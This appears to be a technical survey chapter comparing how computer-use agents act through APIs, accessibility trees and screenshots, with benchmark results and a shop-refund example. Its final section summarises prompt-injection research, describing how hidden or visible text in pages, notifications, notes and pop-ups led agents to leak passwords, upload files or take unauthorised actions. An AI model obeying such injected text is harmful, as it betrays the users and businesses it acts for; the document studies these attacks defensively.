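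2. If the action uses an accessibility reference, such as `r12` for the Refund button, the software looks up the live element again and rejects the action if the element is missing, ambiguous or replaced, or can't carry it out.
3. If the action is a click at coordinates, the software compares the current window layout with the layout at the time of the last screenshot. It checks the size of the desktop, the visible windows, how they overlap, which one is active and which lies under the target point.
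4. If the check passes, the software sends the input and returns to step 1.
5. If the check fails, the software sends nothing for that action and abandons the rest of the batch. It then returns fresh evidence, such as a new screenshot, or tells the agent to observe again.

The software repeats the check for every action because an earlier action in the same batch may change a later one's target. Abandoning the rest of the batch when a check fails keeps later keystrokes out of the wrong window. In one recorded LibreOffice Writer task, the software rejected a batch of clicks before sending any input. The agent worked out new coordinates from the fresh screenshot, and the software carried out all seven actions in the revised batch.

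An error report shows whether the software sent any input and how many steps it completed. The code `effect_unknown` means the input may have gone through. In that case, the agent's instructions are to inspect the computer before trying again, so that it doesn't repeat the action.

The agent can also put wait steps in a batch. A wait step sends no input. It pauses the batch until a window opens, some text appears, an element reaches a given value or an element disappears. For the refund, the batch could be:

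```json
{ "mode": "act",
  "actions": [
    { "type": "type", "ref": "r11", "text": "40" },
    { "type": "wait", "ref": "r11", "value": "40" },
    { "type": "click", "ref": "r12" },
    { "type": "wait", "text": "Refund issued" } ] }
```

If the amount field rejects the text, the first wait times out and the software never presses Refund. If the message doesn't appear, the second wait fails and the agent has to find out what happened. When the agent can't predict what will appear, it can use a `settle` wait, which lasts until the interface has changed and then stopped changing.

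After the batch, the software might report changed values and windows in lines like these, followed by the differences from the last tree the model received:

```
effect: r11 textbox "Amount" value=""→"40"
windows: opened w5 "Confirm refund" (dialog, focused)
```

It can also report "no visible change", or "unknown" with a reason. These reports are evidence of whether the interface changed, which may not be enough to establish the outcome. The system's instructions therefore tell the agent to check each result in a way that suits it, such as reading a saved file back or reloading a web page after changing it.

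In 1,083 task runs by Wang and colleagues with GPT-5.4, the software rejected 88 of 10,783 accessibility and screen calls (0.8%) as stale. Su and colleagues estimated a much higher rate, 17.4%, but they counted changes on the screen and used a different model and harness. Wang and colleagues didn't test a version without the guards, so their results don't show how many wrong actions the guards prevented.

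### What the guards cannot catch

The layout check compares only the windows, not their contents. If a new order pushes the list down within the same browser window, the check detects no change, and the software will allow a click on the wrong customer's button. An accessibility reference is safer here because it belongs to a particular button.

An agent can still click the right button and take the wrong action if its page is out of date. Suppose a colleague refunds order 1042 from another computer. The agent's page may show the same button in the same place until somebody reloads it, and both guards would let the agent refund the order again.

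Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested how agents cope when information changes without notice. One task was to book a vaccination appointment at a clinic:

1. The agent opened a page that listed the location of each vaccination session.
2. When the agent next requested the booking form, the server changed the location of the relevant session in its database and announced nothing.
3. The agent filled in the form and reached a review step before confirming.
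4. The researchers checked the final booking against the new location and the task's other requirements.

The page of locations stayed available, so the agent could have checked it again. The review step had three versions. The first showed nothing extra, the second added a reminder to check and a link to the page, and the third added both of these and the current location.

The second task was to approve insurance claims, and there the policy's limit changed after the agent had read it. The correct amount was

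$$\text{approved} = \min(\text{claimed} - \text{deductible},\ \text{current limit}).$$

For example, with a claim of $500 and a deductible of $50, an agent that remembered a limit of $400 would approve $400 even if the limit had since fallen to $300. In this task, the review step showed either the current policy or no additional information.

| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
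|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

In an earlier round of the clinic test, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 10 cases without the current location at the review step and 10 of 10 with it. Kadu and colleagues treat that round only as a source of hypotheses, because it used an earlier version of their rules and didn't meet one of the conditions they had set in advance. The later round of 16 cases is better evidence because they fixed its design beforehand, and the advantage of showing the location over giving a reminder remains significant after correction for all the tests in the paper.

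The reminder helped little, and the agent followed the link in only one of 16 cases. But showing the location also saved some steps for the agent, which was limited to 48 actions, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of seeing the new value from the benefit of not having to look for it.

Without extra information, Claude Opus 5 failed every clinic case but passed every insurance case. In the insurance runs under this condition, it reread the policy after the change all ten times, while Sonnet 5 did so once. The task wording may explain Opus 5's behaviour, because the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval and the clinic instructions gave no such hint. If so, telling an agent to check the order's refunds immediately before paying could help, though Kadu and colleagues didn't test this directly. The results for the other two models are less certain.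 Sonnet 5's improvement is not significant after correction for all the tests, and Gemini's falls just short of significance even without that correction.

The experiment covers only two tasks in a simulated workplace, with one run per case and condition. The researchers also made the information change soon after the agent had read it, so the failure rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. The experiment doesn't compare interfaces either, because every agent received a screenshot, the page's text and a numbered list of elements. Kadu and colleagues planned a screenshot-only version, but stopped before running any model because some pages didn't fit on the screen and some values were illegible.

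The results suggest that the shop should show the order's current refunds on the final confirmation page. Even then, a colleague could issue a refund in the seconds before the agent presses the button, so the server needs to make the last check. The form or tool call could include the total refunded when the agent last looked, and the server could reject the new refund if that total had changed.

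## What happens to error rates when only the interface changes

With tool calls, an agent could issue the refund in three steps: read order 1042, call `create_refund` and read the order again. On the shop's admin page, the same job might take 30 steps of scrolling, clicking, typing and looking. As with repeated runs, $n$ independent steps that each succeed with probability $p$ all succeed with probability

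$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

At $p = 0.99$, this gives 97% for three steps and 74% for 30. To match the tool calls, the clicking agent would have to make errors a tenth as often, about once in a thousand steps.

The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that a single error ruins the task. It also treats $p$ as fixed, although changing the interface can change both $p$ and $n$. Measuring the real gap requires experiments that keep the model the same.

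An early comparison, in *OSWorld*, changed only what the agents observed. They always acted with mouse and keyboard, for at most 15 steps. GPT-4o completed 5.0% of the tasks from screenshots, 11.4% from the accessibility tree, 11.2% from both together and 4.6% from screenshots with numbered marks. Gemini 1.5 Pro did about equally well with the tree (4.8%) and with screenshots (5.4%), and best with the marks (7.8%). The best type of observation depended on the model, though scores this low are a poor guide to current models.

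### APIs, browsing or both

Song, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Browsing*, also changed which actions the agents could take. They ran three agents on WebArena, all using GPT-4o. The browsing agent read each page's accessibility tree and clicked and typed in a browser. The API agent wrote Python code that called the sites' APIs. The hybrid agent could do either at each step.

| Site | API operations | Browsing | API | Hybrid |
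|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 988 | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 53 | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shop, customer side | 556 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop, admin side | same 556 | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Reddit clone | 31 | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| Tasks across several sites | | 10.4% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| All tasks | | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |

Overall, the hybrid beat browsing alone by 24 points. On GitLab, the map and the customer side of the shop, it did only slightly better than the API agent, so nearly all the gain there came from the APIs. On the admin side and the Reddit clone, where the APIs covered less of the work, it did far better than either of the other agents.

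The admin side is the closest match to the refund task, and the API agent did no better there than the browsing agent. One task was to delete a product's negative reviews. The API agent had no operation for this, and the browsing agent needed too many clicks. The hybrid agent used the API to get the address of the product's page, then deleted the reviews in the browser.

Song and colleagues examined the API agent's work on 100 randomly chosen tasks. Fifty were impossible with the APIs alone. Of the other 50, the agent completed 33, misunderstood 6 and made faulty calls on 11. The solvable tasks needed only 2.1 API calls on average, but the agent averaged 7.8 steps on WebArena tasks, mostly because it also read documentation, corrected errors and checked results. Comparing necessary calls with clicks therefore exaggerates how many steps APIs save.

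The hybrid agent sometimes browsed when an API call would have worked better. One GitLab task was to find the email address of a project's most active contributor. The API agent found it with one call, but the hybrid browsed through the list of commits and ran out of steps. Adding an interface therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it where it helps, and small models on OSWorld-MCP similarly under-used their tools.

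### Removing one interface at a time

Microsoft's Hybrid Computer Use combines code, the accessibility tree and the screen, so Wang and colleagues could remove one and keep the others. They tested GPT-5.4 on 361 OSWorld tasks, three times in each configuration, with a limit of 100 steps. A step is one reply from the model, which may contain several actions. The baseline was CUA Driver, an open-source interface that also supports code, the accessibility tree and the screen.

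The last column gives the formula's prediction. A score of 65.6% with 28.6 steps implies $p = 0.656^{1/28.6} \approx 0.985$, and the other predictions use the same $p$ with each configuration's step count.

| Configuration | Score | Steps per task | Input tokens per task | Time per task | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 65.6% | 28.6 | 0.94 million | 351 s | (used to set $p$) |
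| Without screenshots and mouse | 66.1% | 32.2 | 0.91 million | 352 s | 62.2% |
| Without accessibility | 62.8% | 33.3 | 1.05 million | 402 s | 61.2% |
| Without written guide | 64.0% | 33.5 | 0.96 million | 386 s | 61.0% |
| CUA Driver | 62.3% | 40.7 | 2.18 million | 501 s | 54.8% |

Removing accessibility lowered the score by 2.8 points, and the full system scored higher in all three runs. Removing screenshots and the mouse made no clear difference to the score. The full system was slightly ahead in two runs and 3 points behind in the third. Without screenshots and the mouse, the agent took about 12% more steps, presumably because some things are quicker to see or click than to find in a tree.

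Agents could run code and use the shell in every configuration, so no row gives results for an agent that has only the screen. For the same reason, the second row doesn't show that GPT-5.4 could manage with the accessibility tree alone.

### Why fewer steps help less than the formula predicts

The formula predicts that CUA Driver, which took 42% more steps, should score 10.8 points below the full system, but the measured gap was 3.3 points. Partial credit doesn't explain the discrepancy. The full system earned full credit on 62.4% of tasks and CUA Driver on 60.0%, while the formula predicts 51.0% for CUA Driver.

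One reason is that many errors are harmless. The tools rejected 17.4% of GPT-5.4's accessibility and screen calls for malformed arguments without the written guide, and 1.4% with it. Yet the guide raised the score by only 1.6 points, because the agent can correct a rejected call and send it again, which adds a step but doesn't ruin the task. Some extra steps reduce the risk, such as reading order 1042 again before reporting success.

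Failure can also cause extra steps, since an agent that is stuck keeps trying. The system averaged 22.4 steps on the 189 tasks it completed in every run and, judging from its overall average, about 35 on the rest. Those tasks may have been harder, but either way the average number of steps is an imperfect measure of how many chances the agent had to fail.

Finally, some tasks are beyond the model with any interface. Suppose that only a share $q$ of the tasks is within its reach, so that

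$$P(\text{success}) = q\,p^n.$$

Setting $q = 0.74$ and $p = 0.996$ reproduces the scores of the full system and CUA Driver. It also puts the other three configurations at 64% to 65%, within about 1.5 points of their measured scores. This is only an illustration, since two adjustable numbers will fit almost any two results. But it shows how a block of hard tasks shrinks the gap. The chance of a fatal error per step drops from 1.5% to 0.4%, so saving 12 steps raises the score much less.

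The number of steps matters more when an agent runs out of them. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other models:

| Model | CUA Driver | Hybrid Computer Use | Change in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.3% | 65.6% | −30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.7% | 71.6% | −1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.7% | 67.6% | −17% |
| Grok 4.7 | 67.9% | 74.7% | −22% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash gained almost 13 points, by far the most. It hit the 100-step limit on 148 tasks with CUA Driver, compared with 93 with Hybrid Computer Use. Most of its gain came from those 148 tasks, so a higher limit might have narrowed the gap between the two interfaces. Claude Opus 5.5 never hit the limit with CUA Driver, and it gained 2.9 points with Hybrid Computer Use while taking almost as many steps.

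### What models choose when they have every interface

These four models had the same interfaces but used them differently. Excluding code and shell commands, GPT-5.4 made 80% of its calls through the accessibility interface, Grok 4.7 made 68%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash made 51%, while Claude Opus 5.5 made 94% of its calls through the screen and mouse. Claude Opus 5.5 also sent several actions at once in 58% of the calls that changed something, compared with 11% to 21% for the others.

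After an error, GPT-5.4 switched between the accessibility tree and the screen 37% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 switched once in 55 errors. If a refund button doesn't respond to clicks, an agent that keeps clicking it gets no benefit from having an accessibility tree.

On about 30% of the tasks where GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok used the screen tools, they used them only to take screenshots and acted through the accessibility interface.

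A model's preference for one interface may come from training, so it doesn't prove that the interface is better for that model. Wang and colleagues tested the influence of training by changing the names and formats of the mouse and keyboard actions from the default OpenAI style to a Claude style. GPT-5.4's score fell by 2.0 points and Claude Opus 5.5's rose by 0.8. Each model also made fewer errors in the style it presumably knew from training. The differences are small and rest on two or three runs per version, but GPT-5.4's score fell nearly as much with the unfamiliar action format as it did when accessibility was removed.

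### Longer tasks

If errors do compound, the choice of interface should matter more on OSWorld 2.0, where a task can take hundreds of actions. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a Salesforce agent designed for such tasks. Its main agent has no mouse and works on files, application data and web pages through code. It hands a subtask to a separate screen-using agent only when code isn't enough.

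Each pair of results below uses the same model, and results are comparable only within a pair. The Claude Opus 4.8 runs used the June release of the benchmark, and the Hybrid Computer Use and CUA Driver runs used the August release.

| Model | Interface | Partial score | Full credit | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Screenshots | 54.8% | 20.6% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | StateAct | 61.6% | 26.9% | about $7.80 |
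| Claude Opus 5 | Official computer-use harness | 68.3% | 31.4% | $28.43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Hybrid Computer Use | 72.1% | 35.2% | $22.67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | CUA Driver | 68.8% | 31.5% | $10.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hybrid Computer Use | 72.4% | 32.4% | $10.03 |

In each pair, the second interface scored higher and cost no more. The gains in full credit are less certain than they look. With GPT-6 Astra, the difference is one task out of 108. Wang and colleagues separately list OpenAI's own result for GPT-6 Astra with an ordinary computer-use harness, a partial score of 72.6% on a subset of the tasks. So it's unclear whether the newest models still gain much over screenshots.

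Part of StateAct's large cost advantage comes from its expensive baseline. The newer Claude Opus 5 cost less than half as much as Opus 4.8 in an ordinary computer-use harness.

StateAct's results also contradict the step formula. Counting its helpers, it used an average of 155 model turns per task, compared with 103 for the screenshot agent, and still succeeded more often. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to what the agent observes. In a screenshot, a spreadsheet total can look the same whether the cell contains a formula or a typed number, and hidden rows don't appear, whereas code reads the stored contents exactly. On the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified, where errors from misreading the screen have less time to accumulate, StateAct scored 78.4% and the screenshot agent 77.3%.

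With only a shell, Claude Opus 4.8 reached a partial score of 45.9%, well below the screenshot agent. That version also lacked StateAct's helpers and its final check, so the missing screen explains only part of the drop. In another test, Yang and colleagues gave the main agent control of the mouse and removed the separate screen agent, and the partial score fell from 61.6% to 51.3%. Adding an interface seems able to lower scores if the main agent then has to do all the clicking itself, although this test also changed the division of labour.

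The main agent called the screen agent in only 1.1% of its steps, but those steps occurred in 28 of the 108 tasks. When Yang and colleagues replaced the screen agent's model with a much weaker one and kept Claude Opus 4.8 as the main agent, the partial score on OSWorld 2.0 fell to 43.2%. On OSWorld-Verified, the same replacement lowered the score by less than a point.

Most of StateAct's remaining failures had little to do with the interface. Of the 79 tasks without full credit, Yang and colleagues attribute 38 mainly to a wrong value or a misread instruction. An agent that misreads the shop's refund policy, for example, will pay the wrong amount whether it uses an API or a form. In another 14 tasks, the agent finished with a structural fault, such as a file in the wrong place, that its final check should have caught. A further 22 involved audio, video, real-time interaction or ambiguous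 instructions.

### How hybrid agents choose an interface

Once an agent has several interfaces, something has to decide which one it uses. Four designs handle this differently:

| System | What makes the choice | Usual first choice | When it uses the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFO2 | An agent assigned to each application | The application's API | The API is missing or fails |
| CoAct-1 | A planning model, for each subtask | None | The planner assigns the subtask to the screen agent |
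| StateAct | The main agent | Code and stored data | Code can't reach the target, or the task is visual |
| Hybrid Computer Use | The model, at each call | Depends on where the data is | Drawings, dragging and controls missing from the tree |

*UFO2* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to Microsoft's UFO. The agent uses an API call when it can, because one call can replace many clicks. For clicking, it uses the controls listed in the Windows accessibility tree, plus any that a vision program finds only in the screenshot. This order is similar to Tactile's, except that API calls come first.

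UFO2's fallback would need care with payments. If `create_refund` times out after the server has issued the refund, an agent that switches straight to the refund form will refund the customer twice.

With GPT-4o, UFO2 completed 27.9% of 154 tasks in Windows Agent Arena and 28.6% of 49 Windows tasks adapted from OSWorld. A basic version of UFO2 with the same model, but with only the accessibility tree and clicking, completed 23.4% and 16.3%. OpenAI's Operator, which used screenshots, completed 20.8% and 14.3%, but this comparison is less informative because Operator also used a different model.

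Better detection of controls is a likely cause of the improvement on Windows Agent Arena. Zhang and colleagues found that more than 62% of the basic version's failures there came from controls it had not detected. The full version's access to documentation and records of earlier runs may also have helped. The API calls can't explain the improvement, because the researchers added APIs only for three office applications in the other benchmark.

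The planner in *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) doesn't directly control the computer. It splits the task and assigns each part to a programmer, which writes scripts, or to a screen operator. When a part is finished, the planner receives a summary of the work and a new screenshot. The programmer and the operator don't see each other's history, so whichever works next won't have any detail that the summary omits unless it is visible on the screen.

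They tested the system on OSWorld with each helper alone and with both:

| | Programmer only | Screen operator only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 35.7% | 50.7% | 60.8% |
| Office documents | 40.9% | 43.5% | 64.8% |
| Chrome, Thunderbird and VLC | 16.2% | 58.8% | 66.5% |
| Operating system | 62.5% | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| Average steps | 1.14 | 11.20 | 10.15 |

The programmer took by far the fewest steps but completed the fewest tasks, so step count alone didn't determine success. It failed because many tasks needed something its scripts couldn't reach, the same problem that limited the API agent on WebArena. In office documents, the two helpers had similar success rates, but combining them added 21 points, so they were probably succeeding at different tasks.

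Song and colleagues also found that tasks with more actions failed more often. They argue that shorter runs leave fewer opportunities for error. That may be true, but the correlation alone doesn't establish it, because hard tasks also take more actions.

Favoring stored data, as StateAct does, works well for documents but would be riskier for the refund. If the agent could write to the shop's database, it might mark order 1042 as refunded without triggering the payment. The records would then look right, but the customer would receive nothing. It would be better for the agent to use the shop's own refund operation, even if that means using a form.

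In commercial harnesses such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, the model itself can choose among the available tools at each turn. Wang and colleagues tested Hybrid Computer Use inside these harnesses and added no separate planner. Their written guide tells the model to choose according to where the data is:

- For a file that no application has open, it should use code.
- For a document that is open in an application, it should use the application, which might otherwise overwrite the change when it saves.
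- For a website where the user has logged in, it should use the existing browser session, and not try to rebuild the site's requests from the shell.
- If one targeted search of the accessibility tree misses a visible control, it should use the screen.

For the shop's admin page, the third rule would send the agent to the employee's open browser.

### What else changes along with the interface

Even with the same model, few of these experiments change only the interface. Zhu and Cai's point that a score belongs to the whole configured system applies to nearly all of them. The official OSWorld-Verified results that Yutori reproduces give some idea of how much the harness matters. Four harnesses ran Claude Opus 4.5 with up to 100 steps and a single attempt per task:

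| Harness | Writes code | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent S3 | yes | 66.0% |
| UiPath Screen Agent | no | 67.1% |
| HIPPO Agent | yes | 74.5% |
| VLAA-GUI | yes | 76.3% |

The scores of the three systems that write code differ by more than 10 points, and the score of the one that doesn't falls within their range. On the same leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.1% of the tasks from screenshots alone and 81.5% in Pointer Agent, which can write code. But Pointer Agent is an entirely different harness, so code may account for only part of the 9-point difference.

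Instructions and tool details have a similar effect. After their main experiments, Wang and colleagues revised the tools and written guide of Hybrid Computer Use but kept the same three channels. With the revised version, GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% on 360 OSWorld tasks, 4.4 points more than with the first version. That gain is larger than the first version's lead over CUA Driver, so a change in wording and tool design apparently can matter as much as a change of interface, although the revised version was run only once. Wang and colleagues had added ways to wait for a change on the screen and to enlarge part of a screenshot, made the reports of what each action had changed clearer, and told the agent to send all clicks and typing through the new tools. The number of shell commands fell by 44%.

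CoAct-1's comparison has another problem, because each role uses a different model. OpenAI's o3 does the planning, the smaller o4-mini writes the scripts, and a model trained for computer use operates the screen. Pairing the screen operator with the programmer therefore introduces a second model as well as a second interface. Replacing o4-mini with o3 as the planner raised success by 17.4 points, from 43.4% to 60.8%, while adding the programmer raised it by 10 points.

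The choice of tasks can favour either interface. In *Beyond Browsing*, the researchers wrote 13 of the Reddit clone's 31 API operations without consulting the benchmark's tasks, and the API agent's success rate on that site doubled from 9.4% to 18.9%. The tools in OSWorld-MCP are tied more closely to the benchmark's tasks, since many began as solutions to them.

Researchers can also select tasks on which the choice of interface matters more. When Wang and colleagues compared their system, Hybrid Computer Use, with CUA Driver on macOS, they found that an agent with a shell could finish many of the benchmark's tasks without using the graphical interface. The choice between accessibility and screenshots would hardly have mattered on those tasks, so they kept only 28 that required the graphical interface. Hybrid Computer Use completed 25 of these, while CUA Driver completed 24 and took about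 32% more steps.

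## How hostile instructions reach the model through each interface

In the experiments so far, nobody tried to mislead the agent. A shop can't count on that, because a customer could put a prompt injection in the delivery note of order 1042. The model receives the note in the same prompt as the employee's request and must recognize that only the employee may give it instructions.

The note can reach the model through any of the four interfaces. A tool call can return it as a field of the order, the accessibility tree and the DOM contain it as text, and a screenshot contains it as pixels. Switching interfaces therefore doesn't keep the note from reaching the model, but it does change who else can write to the model and whether an employee looking at the same page would see what they wrote.

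### Who can write to the model

| Interface | Who can write what the model reads | What a person at the screen would probably not see |
|---|---|---|
| API or tool calls | Outsiders whose text the server stores; whoever writes the tool or runs its server | Tool descriptions, and any field the page doesn't display |
| Accessibility tree | Developers of the program or page; anyone whose content it displays | Descriptions meant for screen readers, and text that exists only in the tree |
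| DOM | The site's owner, its users, advertisers and browser extensions | Hidden elements and the page's code |
| Screenshots | Anyone who can get something drawn on the screen | Very little, apart from text too small or faint to notice |

Outsiders write much of what a shop stores, including names, addresses, reviews and delivery notes. But the shop's developers decide which fields a tool returns. If `get_order` returns only the amount paid and any earlier refunds, the model never receives the delivery note. A screenshot of the order page includes the note even when the task doesn't require it.

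Tool descriptions come from the tool's developer or from the company that runs the MCP server. Many harnesses send every description with every request, so a hostile one would reach the model even if the agent never called that tool. The employee would normally have no reason to read it. With WebMCP, the web page supplies the descriptions, so a hostile site could put instructions in them as well as in the page's text.

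Developers write the names and descriptions of controls in the accessibility tree, but they often build them from other people's data. If a shop labels each button "Refund" followed by the customer's name, a customer could put an instruction in the label by entering it as their name.

*Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025) lists comment sections, personal profiles, forum entries and advertisements as places where outsiders can add text to someone else's web page. The site's owner or a malicious browser extension can add text anywhere on the page. The harness determines how much of this text reaches the model. Raw HTML includes all of it. A filter that checks an element's position and opacity, as Browser Use's does, should drop some of the hidden text, but it would keep a hostile instruction in a visible product review.

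A screenshot of the whole desktop can include notifications, chat windows and pictures unrelated to the task, and any of these could carry hostile instructions. In *VPI-Bench*, a benchmark of visual attacks, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) note that people can usually spot such instructions easily, but this doesn't help once the user has handed over the task and stopped watching. They also cite earlier attacks that altered the pixels of an image, so a picture can influence a model without containing any readable instruction.

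A hybrid agent can receive text from all these people, but it can also compare its inputs. A sentence that appears in the accessibility tree but not in the screenshot is a reason for suspicion, although much legitimate text is also invisible, such as the image descriptions that blind users rely on. A harness that discarded all invisible text would also discard the names of icon buttons that have no visible label.

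### Hidden text on web pages

Johnson and colleagues tested an agent that read web pages only through the accessibility tree. They built it with BrowserGym, an open-source framework for web agents, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The hostile text was in the page's HTML, where styling could hide it from visitors.

The researchers used pages from five real websites and tried 200 different user instructions on each. On every site, the agent carried out the attacker's chosen action at least 83% of the time. The rate was lowest when that action was clicking a banner advertisement.

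In a second test, the researchers put the hostile text in a pop-up window on copies of login pages, to simulate a malicious browser extension. They prepared the attack on eight pages and tried it on eleven others. The agent gave away the username or password on six of the eleven, including three where it gave away both.

The attack often failed when the user's instruction pointed to a single obvious action, such as clicking a named logo. The same text also failed when Johnson and colleagues tried it on two other small models. The high rates therefore show what an attacker could do after preparing for one small model, not how often the same text would succeed against an agent whose model the attacker didn't know.

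### Nine routes into a phone agent

*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) compares more places where hostile text can sit. It tests two frameworks for agents that operate Android phones, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, each with two open models, Gemma4:31B and Qwen3.6:35B. Both frameworks rely mainly on the accessibility tree and can add screenshots.

A trial had three stages:

1. The researchers gave the agent a harmless task on a real phone, such as summarising today's calendar events.
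2. They placed hostile text somewhere the agent would encounter it. For eight of the nine routes, its aim was to make the agent leave its task, open the phone's settings, find the build number (which identifies the installed version of Android) and report it.
3. They read the full record of the run. The attack counted as successful only if the agent finished the attacker's task and revealed the result.

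A build number is harmless, but an agent that fetches one because of an instruction in a calendar entry might also fetch something private. The ninth route was a guide for MobileRun's planner on how to use a particular app. It contained hostile instructions to take other unauthorised actions, such as sending out information the agent had seen.

MobileRun ran in four configurations. The model either chose actions directly or worked from a separate planner's instructions, and it either received screenshots or didn't. Each combination of route, configuration and model had five trials, so most routes had 20 trials per model. Mobile-Use ran in one configuration, with screenshots, so it had five trials per route and model. The total was 420 trials.

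| Where the hostile text was | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Overlay in Chrome, during a Chrome task | 75% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Overlay from Chrome, during a task in another app | 50% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| Accessibility tree only | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Terms and conditions on a web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
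| Description of a calendar event | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Text of a note | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Notes field of a contact | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Guide for the planner | 100% | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Average of the routes tested | 82% | 54% | 75% | 15% |

The test of the accessibility-only route used an app that showed ordinary text on screen and placed an additional instruction only in the accessibility tree. With MobileRun, the attack succeeded in 19 of 20 trials using Gemma and 13 of 20 using Qwen. If the trials were independent, the true success rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 99% for Gemma and 43% to 82% for Qwen.

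Those rates are almost the same as for the terms and conditions on a web page. The tasks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it gives no sign that hiding the text made it more or less persuasive. Hiding it did mean that nobody watching the phone could have noticed it.

In MobileRun, hostile instructions were least effective when they appeared in overlays from another app. They were generally more effective inside content that the user had asked the agent to read, especially with Qwen. This is a problem for any agent whose job is to read other people's text, because telling it to ignore notes and messages would also stop it from doing its job.

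Which framework was safer depended on the model when Mobile-Use was compared with the most similar MobileRun configuration, which also has a planner and screenshots. On the eight routes that the frameworks share, attacks with Gemma as the model succeeded 57.5% of the time against MobileRun and 75% against Mobile-Use. With Qwen, they succeeded 45% of the time against MobileRun and 15% against Mobile-Use. Mobile-Use had a lower average attack success rate with both models, but that average leaves out the planner's guide and covers only runs with screenshots.

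Counting only completed attacks also misses some of the damage. Deivasigamani and colleagues separately recorded trials in which the agent took at least one unauthorised action towards the attacker's goal. When Qwen read the hidden text in Mobile-Use, the attack succeeded in two of five trials, but the agent took an unauthorised action in four. With the calendar event, no attack succeeded, but the agent took an unauthorised action in two of five trials. An agent that opens the refund form for the wrong order and then gets stuck has avoided losing the shop money only by luck.

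The percentages are rough estimates. Each setting had only five trials, so a single trial moves a result by 20 points. Earlier trials may also have left a settings page open or a search in the history, which could make a later attack easier. The study covers only two open models and one family of phones, and the leading commercial models may resist these attacks much better.

### What screenshots changed

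MobileRun's configurations allow a comparison in which the tasks, attacks, framework and model stay the same and the agent gains only a screenshot.

| | Gemma, tree only | Gemma, tree and screenshots | Qwen, tree only | Qwen, tree and screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses actions directly | 85% | 90% | 55% | 43% |
| Separate planner | 89% | 62% | 58% | 51% |

The rise from 85% to 90% is two trials out of 40, so it could easily be chance. The fall from 89% to 62% is 12 trials out of 45, which is less likely to be chance. The declines with Qwen were five trials out of 40 and three out of 45.

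Screenshots did little to stop the hidden-text attack, though they might be expected to help most there because the model could see that a sentence in the tree isn't on the screen. Across both ways of choosing actions, the attack succeeded against Gemma in 9 of 10 trials without screenshots and 10 of 10 with them, and against Qwen in 7 of 10 without and 6 of 10 with. Having both the tree and the screenshot is apparently not enough if nothing makes the model compare them.

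Most of Gemma's large improvement was against attacks that used text a person could have seen, in notifications, overlays, calendar events and contacts. In some of those cases the agent still carried out part of the attack. With a planner and screenshots, attacks through contacts succeeded in three of five trials, but the agent took an unauthorised action in all five. Across all nine routes, screenshots reduced Gemma's rate of unauthorised actions from 91% to 73%, a smaller drop than in its rate of completed attacks. So the screenshots may have made the agent worse at finishing the attacker's task as well as better at refusing it.

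### Instructions in plain sight

*VPI-Bench* tested agents against hostile text that was visible on the screen. Cao and colleagues built working imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email site, and wrote 306 test cases. The text appeared in pop-ups on the first three sites, in chat messages on Messenger and in emails on the email site. It included instructions to upload a private file, delete a file or send a message. Three language models judged each run by majority vote. Their verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time on whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and 95% of the time on whether it had completed it.

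Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran in two harnesses. Anthropic's computer-use harness gave it screenshots and access to the local machine, including its files and a shell. The Browser Use harness gave it only a browser. Each cell shows the share of attacks the agent attempted, followed by the share it completed.

| Where the hostile text was | Computer-use harness | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up on Amazon | 48% / 32% | 100% / 100% |
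| Pop-up on Booking.com | 59% / 37% | 100% / 98% |
| Pop-up on BBC News | 19% / 17% | 100% / 97% |
| Message in Messenger | 59% / 46% | 23% / 17% |
| Email | 38% / 37% | 42% / 37% |

These results are good evidence that visible text can hijack an agent that works from screenshots, but they don't isolate the effect of screenshots. They also don't establish that pop-ups are more dangerous to an agent that can read a page's code. The order reversed on Messenger, and the harnesses differed in too many ways to support that conclusion. Anthropic's had its own defences against prompt injection, and Browser Use's had none. The computer-use harness was tested on 219 cases, many of which needed local files, and the browser harness on 87. The visible text was also in the HTML, so a browser agent could have read it there without looking at the page.

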